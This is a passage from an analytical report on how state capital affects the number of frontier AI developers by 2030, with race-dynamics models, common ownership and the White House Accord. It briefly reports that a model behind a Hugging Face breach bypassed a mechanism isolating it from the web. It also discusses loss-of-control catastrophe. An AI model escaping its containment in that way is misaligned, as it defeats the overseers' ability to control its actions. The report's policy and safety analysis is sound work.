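| Losses from mergers and displacement | −0.2 |
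| Total | 6.6 |

The allowance for mergers comes from a prediction market, *Will any two top AI labs merge by EOY 2027?*, which gave a 9 percent chance that two of the five largest American developers would merge within about two years. At the same rate, the chance over four years is 17 percent. That figure is only a rough guide because very few people were betting.

The central estimate is therefore six or seven frontier developers at the end of 2030, about the same as today, with a plausible range of three to ten. State capital raises the expected total from 6.3 to 6.6.

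### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Low and high values | Developers added by state capital |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of Gulf programmes that reach the frontier | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Share of newcomers still there at the end of 2030 | 40% to 80% | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| State capital's share of the start-ups' success | 3% to 30% | 0.23 to 0.36 |
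| Existing developers lost for each one added | 0.4 to 0 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| State capital's share of trailing developers' survival | 5% to 30% | 0.22 to 0.32 |
| Number of start-ups that reach the frontier | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The estimate depends most on Abu Dhabi's chance of success. It depends least on the number of successful start-ups, because private investors would fund most of them anyway. State capital adds 0.05 developers if every input is at its low value and 1.0 if every input is at its high value. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so 0.1 to 0.6 is a more reasonable range.

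One large investment could change the estimate more than any row in the table. Suppose a fund in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh invested about $50 billion over four years in a start-up with a proven team. If that gave the start-up a 50 percent chance of reaching the frontier and the fund deserved 80 percent of the credit, the estimate would rise from 0.26 to 0.45, and most of these forecasts would be out of date.

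### Could AI research let the leaders pull away?

The estimate assumes that followers can keep up roughly as well as they do now. This may stop being true as AI does more of the research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the view that once AI systems fully automate AI research, the pace of progress will depend only on how good a developer's best system is, so any lead would grow at an increasing rate. FutureSearch concludes that investors in the new start-ups do not expect this to happen soon.

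In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure how close AI is to the point where its progress would keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding researchers and chips. In their model, this happens if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

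Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point improvement in Claude currently raises engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, and sixteen successive gains of 9 percent multiply productivity by four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, but also that each new point raises productivity more than the last. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

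But a follower could drop out long before progress becomes self-sustaining. A developer that is three months behind today and improves at 80 percent of the leader's pace would fall another fifth of a month behind every month, so it would pass the six-month limit after 15 months. To stay within the limit until the end of 2030, it would have to improve at no less than about 94 percent of the leader's pace. The leader could easily gain more than a 6 percent advantage by keeping its best coding models for its own researchers.

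The main reason to doubt this outcome is that research results spread. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a similar model to several organisations. If they share improvements, progress across the field can be self-reinforcing even when no single developer's progress would be. Followers would then speed up along with the leaders. Published papers, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs spread improvements today, but a leader that expected to widen its lead would have good reason to share less.

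If the leaders pull away, two or three frontier developers would be a better forecast than six or seven, and state capital would add almost none. Even a higher count could be misleading, because if AI improves twice as fast in 2030 as it does now, a developer six months behind will have a model as far below the leader's as a developer a year behind has today.

### Could cheaper training let more developers catch up?

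*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the opposite case. In April 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected a frontier training run to cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. DeepSeek's R1 model then matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. The essay also argues that the leaders never had much of an advantage in data, because most of their training text came from the public internet.

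Like other low figures for Chinese models, the $6 million leaves out most of the real cost. Fourteen companies did overtake GPT-4 within 18 months, which supports part of the argument, but OpenAI had improved its own models several times by then. A test that allowed developers to be 18 months behind would count many more than the six-month test does.

Evidence also suggests that followers with few chips benefit less from new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that most past improvements in training methods worked best at large scale. In their extreme example, a better method helps only as long as a developer has enough computing power to use it. Suppose two developers know the same advanced methods, but one has 100 units of computing power and the other has 10. If methods worked equally well at every scale, the first would get ten times as much out of them. In the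 extreme case, it gets a hundred times as much. A laboratory that copied the leader's methods would then gain little unless it could also afford similar computing power.

If training became much cheaper for small developers, nine or ten of them might pass the test in 2030. Doubling the Gulf programmes' chances and using FutureSearch's figure of 1.7 start-ups raises state capital's contribution to about 0.4 developers. That estimate is probably too high, because cheap training would also make it easier for private investors to fund newcomers without state help.

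## How the number of developers and their shared owners affect the race

The central estimate is that state capital will add about a quarter of a frontier developer by 2030 and make several existing ones slightly larger. Either change could alter race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to move faster or spend less on safety because rivals might get ahead. Economists and AI researchers have modelled this pressure, but their models rest on assumed numbers, so they are more useful for judging whether an extra developer raises or lowers risk than for predicting the level of risk.

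### When an extra team raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI works, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

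Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.7 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is 0.7 minus 0.4, or 0.3. The weaker team can beat that only by cutting safety to just under 0.2, which gives it about a 20 percent chance of a prize worth 1. If it accepts defeat, it has a 40 percent chance of an outcome worth half as much, so the two options are equally good. The weaker team therefore has no reason to overtake, and the leader has no reason to cut safety further. The risk of disaster is 60 percent. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

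A third team changes this result only if it changes the gap at the top:

- With a capability of 0.6, it halves the leader's lead, and the risk rises to 80 percent.
- With a capability of 0.4, it has no effect.
- With a capability of 1.0, it becomes the leader with a lead of 0.3, and the risk falls to 40 percent.

A state-backed developer would probably resemble the team at 0.4. It might count as a frontier developer while five months behind the leader, but OpenAI and Google are already closer to the leader than that.

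On average, though, a newcomer drawn at random narrows the lead. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with enmity at 0.5. In the first three columns of results, μ is 1, so full safety slows a team by as much as the gap between the most and least capable teams possible. In the last column, μ is 4, so capability matters much more.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them | Each knows only its own, μ = 4 |
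|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 5% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 3% |
| 6 | 67% | 76% | 72% | 6% |
| 7 | 71% | 78% | 75% | 13% |

When no team knows any team's capability, or every team knows all of them, each extra team raises the risk unless capability matters so much that the risk stays at zero. When each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can lower the risk, as the third team does in the last column, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At this level of enmity, a seventh team would lower the risk only if μ were above about 7.8. Real developers are somewhere between knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's, since they can test each other's released models but not the unreleased ones.

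This model ignores what losing teams do, because it assumes only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. That omission matters for late entrants, which may be the most tempted to take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played rival companies for an average of ten rounds and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. A game between two anonymous players is weak evidence about how a company with a reputation and regulators would behave, but it is a reason not to assume that a trailing developer is harmless.

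### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models frontier AI developers, any of which can cause a catastrophe that destroys what every developer stood to gain. A catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI models more capable. It always devotes 5 percent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

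Slower development gives safety research more time. At the assumed rate, a year of research cuts the danger at every later stage by 64 percent. But a slower developer also spends longer running models that are already dangerous, so delay helps only if the extra research reduces the danger by more than the longer exposure adds.

The developers also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving a month before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against that rival by about 1.08, and arriving a year before multiplies them by 2.5. A developer with two rivals, both a year behind, wins the prize 55 percent of the time.

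Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce danger before a developer accepts it. With three developers, arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25 percent because money sooner is better than money later, and 2.5 percent because of the better odds of winning. That makes 2.75 percent in total. But each developer counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates, since the other two bear the rest. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if that lowers the total hazard by three times as much, or about 8.3 percent. (A hazard of 1 percent is about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, though the two diverge at high levels.)

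A common rule that sets the same research share for every developer removes both distortions, because the decision takes the whole hazard into account and no developer gains a head start. The industry would then accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent, which is why the two outcomes differ so much.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
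|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three developers, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research, and it reflects only the developers' own interests, not what customers lose by waiting. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule leads to a takeoff of 30 months and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

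Removing the contest for the prize closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap. If each developer already counted all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest would close only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two distortions, the contest and the uncounted hazard, multiply each other. A developer that bears a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize.

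### From six developers to seven

If the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers, an extra developer makes each one race harder. Each then bears a smaller part of the danger from its own speed and has one more rival to take the prize from. With two developers, each needs a 5.0 percent reduction in hazard to be persuaded to wait a month. That rises to 8.3 percent with three developers and 10.6 percent with four.

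The other possibility is that every developer adds a fixed amount of danger. Spreading the prize among more rivals then weakens each one's incentive, so each developer does less research once there are more than three. Total risk can still rise because there are more developers. A developer in a field of five needs the same 7.5 percent reduction as one in a field of two, so it does the same amount of research, but five developers together create two and a half times as much hazard as two.

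Gan calculates outcomes for up to five developers. The next table extends them to seven with the same formulas. The risks in the last column are estimates interpolated between published values.

| Developers | Reduction needed, total hazard fixed | Risk | Reduction needed, hazard fixed per developer | Approximate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 53% | 7.5% | 56% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 75% | 8.3% | 75% |
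| 4 | 10.6% | 81% | 8.0% | 83% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 81% | 7.5% | 87% |
| 6 | 14.0% | 81% | 7.0% | 89% |
| 7 | 15.3% | 81% | 6.5% | 91% |

A seventh developer therefore adds nothing to the risk in the first version and about two percentage points in the second. In the first, four developers are already spending everything they can on capability research, so a seventh can't speed them up. In the second, state capital's expected contribution of 0.26 developers would add less than half a point. Losing developers would change the risk much more. If the leaders pulled away and only two or three remained, the modeled risk would be 53 to 75 percent instead of 81 to 91 percent.

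### What the 18 months depends on

The 18 months is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also supplied the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the choice of three developers. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the importance of a head start at the value that produces this behaviour. The model's result is the 69 months, and the gap between the two figures shows how strong the incentives must be if developers really behave this way.

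Other assumed inputs include computing power that doubles every six months, a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and research that speeds up only with the square root of the computing power it uses. For some inputs, no value for the head start makes developers choose the assumed 50 percent:

- A takeoff shorter than about 13 months makes delay less useful, because each extra month at a dangerous level of capability adds more exposure.
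- A chance of catastrophe below about 11.8 percent at full speed leaves too little danger to hold developers back, so they would do more than 50 percent even with no prize for speed.
- The fit also fails if too much of the danger comes from running existing models and too little from training new ones.

The calibration fails in these cases, but that does not mean developers stop racing. With a 12-month takeoff and the original value for a head start, they race at the 95 percent limit.

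The second failure matters most, because surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent for very bad outcomes. Those answers don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so the probability in the model should be higher. But someone who thinks the danger is closer to 10 percent than 75 percent should rely little on the exact results. At 25 percent, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69.

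Developers in the model also can't change their research share in response to events, and their income from customers doesn't affect their choices. Anthropic now pays for much of its computing with revenue from sales, so a real developer would give up more than one in the model by taking chips away from customers.

### A fixed pool of resources

The effect of a newcomer also depends on where its resources come from. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be dangerous.

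This result applies to a newcomer that takes researchers and chips from existing developers. A fund that raises the industry's total spending also increases the average firm's resources. In the model, that always speeds up AGI, but its effect on danger depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from AGI, and extra resources make it safer because firms can increase both speed and safety. Extra resources make AGI more dangerous above that number, where firms expect to lose from AGI but keep racing because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them anyway.

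This helps explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. If so, the industry is already above the critical number, and either a new developer or more money for existing ones would add to the danger. But executives could also do this because they think their own company is the most careful, in which case their behavior would not be evidence about the critical number.

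In the model, a government-backed project that put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more cautious. Gan finds a similar but limited effect when one of three existing developers almost stops its capability research. Its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the benefit of a rule that binds all developers. None of the state investors described so far has asked for this kind of restraint, and a new developer that started from behind would give up a lot by adopting it.

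### Hidden progress

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two developers could slow down without an agreement. In their model, each developer can change its speed at any time, between 0 (a complete pause) and 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g. When the more capable developer gets ahead of safety research, both developers risk a disaster that would end their profits. A developer's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

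Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, and the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both developers race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is more profitable than restraint and they can't sustain a slower pace. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, or 1, constant racing is unstable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, either racing or restraint can last, so each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

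Restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide their progress. If a developer can conceal a new model for six months, it can race for that long before its rival responds. With g at 0.5, it gains a lead equal to three months of development at full speed. The length of the delay makes a difference at intermediate hazards, where restraint holds only if the rival responds soon enough. Restraint fails at low hazards and holds at high ones, whatever the delay.

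A newcomer that releases its models would therefore disturb the others less than one that keeps them private. Abu Dhabi's K2 Horizon is an open-weight model, while Safe Superintelligence plans no releases for now. The race model includes only two developers, however, so it can't be used to estimate how much harder restraint becomes with seven.

Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information, finding that teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. The results differ because teams in their model choose their safety level only once, so a team that knows a rival is close can only cut its own safety. Developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other over time, so each has a reason to hold back if it expects the other to notice. This is closer to how an industry that releases new models every few months works.

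### Larger leaders without a new entrant

State capital has so far done more to enlarge existing developers than to create new ones. With more money, a developer can buy more chips and run more experiments and larger training runs. In the first version of Gan's model, extra chips don't change the pace when there are three developers, because each can reach its preferred pace with a smaller share of its computing power and use the rest to serve customers. With four or more, developers already devote as much computing power as they can to capability research, so extra chips speed them up. By Gan's formula, doubling every developer's computing power would shorten the takeoff from 14.6 months to about 11.5, assuming they stayed at that limit.

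State capital has added far less than that. By the earlier estimate, it gave Anthropic $1–3 billion more than the company would otherwise have raised, or about 2.5 to 7.5 percent of a year's computing costs at the current rate. If Anthropic had that much extra computing power throughout the takeoff, it would finish four to eleven days sooner. The effect would be larger if a fund supplied money that nobody else would, for example after a market crash.

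Faster development can also make restraint impossible. Suppose new chips doubled the top speed of both developers in the example from Fudenberg and Koh, while safety research continued at its old pace. The hazard needed to sustain restraint would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. Two developers facing a hazard of 0.8, who could previously have slowed down together, could then only race. If the money sped up safety research instead, restraint would become easier.

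The effect also depends on which developer grows. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that in a perpetual race, where companies compete to stay ahead with no finish line, a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when the runner-up is far behind. In the earlier example with two teams, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the risk of disaster from 60 to 40 percent. A fund that backed only the leader might therefore make it more careful. But Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have each bought shares in more than one developer, which gives all of those developers more to spend and does little to widen anyone's lead.

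### Why shared owners might soften competition

MGX owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds stakes in several competing companies. This could weaken competition among the three and counteract the effect of the larger budgets, because an investor in all of them gains little when one takes business from another.

Tecu (2021), in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, sets out the three assumptions behind the argument that companies with the same owners should compete less aggressively. Weaker competition has to raise the companies' profits, owners have to care about the value of everything they own, and managers have to take their owners' interests into account.

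The same reasoning applies to safety. If one owner controlled all three developers in Gan's model, it would take into account the danger to all of them and gain nothing if one won the prize instead of another. It would therefore choose the pace of the common rule, 69 months instead of 18.

Partial sharing would help too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adapts Armstrong and colleagues' model to developers that promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Losing then matters less to each developer, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If the winner gave half of its prize to causes that every developer valued as much as its own profits, enmity in the two-team example would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The leader would double its safety level to 0.8, and the risk of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 percent.

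### The dispute over airlines

The best-known evidence that common ownership weakens competition comes from American airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2014) found that ticket prices rose on routes where the competing airlines came to have more owners in common. When the fund manager BlackRock bought Barclays Global Investors, a takeover that had little to do with airlines, it combined the two firms' airline holdings. Prices then rose more on the routes where this increased common ownership most.

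Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) dispute this in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. They conclude that the link between common ownership and prices comes from market shares, not from who owns or controls the airlines. The measure of common ownership combines investors' stakes with each airline's share of passengers on a route. Market shares and prices affect each other, so the measure can be linked to prices even if investors have no effect on them.

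Azar and colleagues replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that their critics' test was faulty. The test was supposed to hold market shares fixed, but the quantity it used was strongly correlated with them because airlines enter and leave the data over time.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat bankruptcies. Shareholders formally lose control of a bankrupt airline, and some studies find that shared ownership has no significant effect on prices when they set shareholders' control to zero for those periods. Azar and colleagues found a stronger effect when they left the bankruptcies out. Tecu, defending a study she co-wrote, argues that setting control to zero creates large artificial swings in the data. She accepts that the influence of market shares is a more serious concern, and that the original study only partly dealt with it.

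The airline evidence therefore suggests that common ownership may raise prices, but it is too disputed to assume the same effect in another industry. It also concerns ticket prices, while the main question for AI is how fast developers move and how much they spend on safety.

### Could MGX's stakes slow the race?

The effect is probably very small, because MGX's stakes are small. In the standard theory, managers weigh each owner's interests according to its influence. Suppose MGX had 1.5 percent of the profits and votes at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and no other Anthropic shareholder owned any of OpenAI. If Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, also owned 10 percent of the shares, its managers would value a dollar of OpenAI's profit at less than half a cent of Anthropic's. If the founders owned only 2 percent, the managers would value it at about two cents.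 If managers at both companies used the half-cent weight, the risk in the two-team example would fall from 60 percent to about 59.7 percent.

Investors can influence companies without voting on strategy. Tecu points to managers' pay, private meetings, and the possibility that investors with stakes in several companies don't push any of them to compete. The last seems the most realistic for an airline with no dominant owner. It is less plausible at Anthropic or SpaceX, where the founders control most of the votes, have much to gain from winning, and don't need MGX to push them to compete. A private developer that expected to ask MGX for more money might pay attention to its wishes, but other investors could replace most of that money.

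MGX may not want a slower race, because its data-centre investments, such as Aligned and Stargate, earn more when developers buy more computing power. Tecu describes a similar complication with airlines, where some investors gain from cheaper tickets because they also own companies in other industries. One study found that such holdings were associated with lower ticket prices. A catastrophe would hurt MGX's whole portfolio, but MGX's stated interest so far has been in its companies' growth.

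Amazon is a more important shared owner than any sovereign fund. It has a large non-voting stake in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which would buy about 6 percent of the company at the round's valuation. It also supplies computing power, so it could slow a developer by withholding capacity. But selling that computing power gives it the same reason as MGX to want its customers to keep spending.

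## What more or fewer developers mean for safety agreements

In these models, a rule that binds every developer reduces risk much more than restraint by one developer. Rivals will accept such a rule only if they can agree on whom it covers, what each developer must do, how they can check one another's compliance, and what a developer would lose by cheating. A new developer can make all of this harder, particularly if it belongs to a foreign government.

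Suppose six developers sign an agreement that collapses if any of them breaks it, and each has a 95 percent chance of complying. The agreement then has a 74 percent chance of surviving. Adding a seventh developer that is just as reliable lowers that chance to 70 percent, while adding one with an 80 percent chance of complying lowers it to 59 percent. The newcomer's reliability therefore matters more than the rise in the number of developers. Real developers watch each other, so each is more likely to comply if the others do.

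### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They include five of the six current frontier developers; the sixth, Moonshot, is Chinese. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

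The text is under 400 words long and has four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Each company agreed to:

- build internal controls that monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking other systems
- give an internal team the job of making sure the controls work
- hire an independent external auditor
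- set up an independent board committee to review the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Deutscher notes that several already had some of these safeguards, which do not always work. OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

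The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and aim to have its board committee meet. The auditors' work has no deadline. The task force has also told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

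The accord has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish their audit results. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories left open the possibility of making it law later. The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Audits could still reduce the danger if they led to more safety research. If every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the modelled chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though developers would race harder.

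An agreement on the speed of AI development would probably have to include China. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Team Human, a new public campaign, is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

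### Adding a developer that another state owns

Congress could bind five of today's six frontier developers with one law. Binding the sixth, Moonshot, would require the cooperation of a second government. A frontier developer in Abu Dhabi would add a third government and complicate negotiations, but probably less than Moonshot's arrival did, because an agreement that covers every frontier developer already has to be international.

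The terms would be harder to settle because a newcomer and a leader want different limits. Suppose the leader has six gigawatts of computing power and the newcomer has one. If each may use 10 percent of its capacity to make models more capable, the leader gets 600 megawatts and the newcomer gets 100, which preserves the leader's advantage. If each may use 500 megawatts, the newcomer can use half of its capacity and the leader only about 8 percent. The newcomer's government would probably argue for the second rule, and could present the first as an attempt by the leaders to make their lead permanent.

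Verification would raise questions of sovereignty. A state might use the same data centre for its developer and its intelligence services, and would then be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors. Abu Dhabi has already made one large concession of this kind, when G42 agreed to build a system that lets American officials check who is using its clusters. But to enforce a limit on research, inspectors would need to know how much of a cluster is used for training, not just who is using it.

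A fine from the UAE would have little effect on a developer the state owns, because the money would only move from one part of the state to another. Other countries would need a different threat, and the United States has one because it controls the supply of chips. G42's approval to import them lapses in April 2027 unless the US government acts. Washington could therefore punish a Gulf developer for breaking an agreement more easily than it could Moonshot. But it might overlook a breach by an ally that has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

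State ownership could make compliance simpler in one respect. A ruler could order a state-owned laboratory to slow down without having to persuade founders or outside shareholders, although the same ruler could also order it to speed up again.

### Abu Dhabi and the Seoul commitments

State-backed developers are among the 20 companies that have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

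G42, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, were among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Moonshot and DeepSeek did not sign.

In the framework it published in February 2025, G42 committed to monitoring whether its models could help with biological attacks or cyberattacks. If G42 can't protect a dangerous model well enough against theft, it has to pause development of that model's capabilities. That promise is stricter than anything in the White House Accord, though G42 decides for itself whether its protection is good enough. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did not include TII in its December 2025 list of twelve companies with published frameworks.

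The table compares the two agreements.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 companies from six countries | Six American companies |
| Main promise | Publish risk limits, and stop if a model can't stay within them | Internal controls, with a team and a board committee to oversee them |
| Outside checks | Each company decides | An external auditor that the company hires |
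| Limit on speed | Only if a company's own risk limits require it | None |
| Penalties | None | None |

The list of Seoul signatories is also out of date. Abu Dhabi's best model, K2 Horizon, comes from the university MBZUAI, which did not sign. Saudi Arabia founded HUMAIN a year after the summit. Naver signed and published a framework, but it is no longer in South Korea's national model programme, and none of the three remaining teams signed. An agreement that lists its members by name will keep missing new developers unless it has a rule for adding them.

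MBZUAI's openness partly makes up for its absence from safety agreements, since other developers can test K2 Horizon without an inspector. But if the model turned out to be dangerous, MBZUAI could not withdraw copies people had already downloaded.

Openness could slow the race if every developer adopted it. In Gan's model, developers that all publish their capability findings immediately slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody can get ahead and each bears all the danger its research adds. A single open developer in Abu Dhabi would not have that effect, because the leaders could read its findings while keeping their own private.

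### What the law requires outside the United States and China

A new developer that signs no safety agreement could still face legal duties at home. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. They looked for provisions in four areas: risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models.

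The prohibitions mostly apply after a model is in use. They cover how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Several governments have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none have the power to act on their findings.

A frontier developer in most of these countries would therefore have more freedom in how it trains and tests models than one in the EU. A company might move to such a country to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. The laws may be weak partly because these countries have had no frontier developer to regulate, and a government could tighten them once it had one. A government that owned the developer and wanted it to catch up quickly would have less reason to do so. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of the gaps on their own, without waiting for an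 international agreement on which capabilities to ban.

A foreign developer that offers its model in the EU has to follow EU law. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. K2 Horizon may fall below that threshold. Judging by its name, it uses 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb used earlier, it would have to train on about 72 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, roughly twenty times as many as TII used for Falcon 180B. European regulators can also designate a model below the threshold, but a threshold based on computing power could easily miss an efficient newcomer.

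Researchers disagree about how far EU rules influence developers elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe the view that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write more documents for its European customers. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a developer that signs the code will probably follow it worldwide because separate versions would cost too much. Neither argument applies to a state-backed laboratory that serves only its own government.

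### Could investors and hosts ask for restraint?

Capital-rich states can influence safety without having their own developer. A fund could make its investment conditional on an outside audit, for example, or ask to see the results. The known terms of the Gulf and Singaporean investments in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contain no such condition.

Norway's wealth fund provides some evidence that a state investor can press companies on AI. In 2023 its manager published expectations for responsible AI, including that boards should take responsibility for the risks. In February 2024 the fund backed a shareholder proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines. The proposal failed with about 37.5 percent of the vote, which is a lot for one that management opposed. But the proposal asked only for disclosure, and Apple has no controlling shareholder, whereas the founders of Meta,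 SpaceX and Anthropic can outvote everyone else on most matters.

State funds have more leverage over a private developer that needs money than over a listed one. OpenAI is still private and may raise another round before it goes public. MGX and Temasek could make their investment conditional on OpenAI sharing its audit reports with investors, which would be a small burden for the company. Slowing down would be a much larger sacrifice, and OpenAI could probably find other investors if funds demanded it. State funds would have more bargaining power after a market crash, but a fund trying to protect its investment then may be the least willing to ask for a slowdown.

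Countries that host large data centres also have some influence, because an agreement on computing power would have to cover all of those sites. If inspectors could visit only sites in the United States, a developer could move its training abroad. The UAE's cooperation would therefore become more important as the Abu Dhabi campus grows.

A host has less power to press for limits. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be 3 to 4 percent of the capacity forecasters expected OpenAI to have at the end of 2026, so OpenAI could do without the site if Abu Dhabi demanded restraint in return for electricity. Abu Dhabi would also risk its chip supply if the US government objected to the demand.

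These states also profit from fast AI development. If MGX's stake in Anthropic is worth about $25 billion, MGX would lose $5 billion on paper from a slowdown that reduced Anthropic's value by a fifth. The prospect of such losses is a good reason to doubt that a fund will volunteer to lead a campaign for limits.

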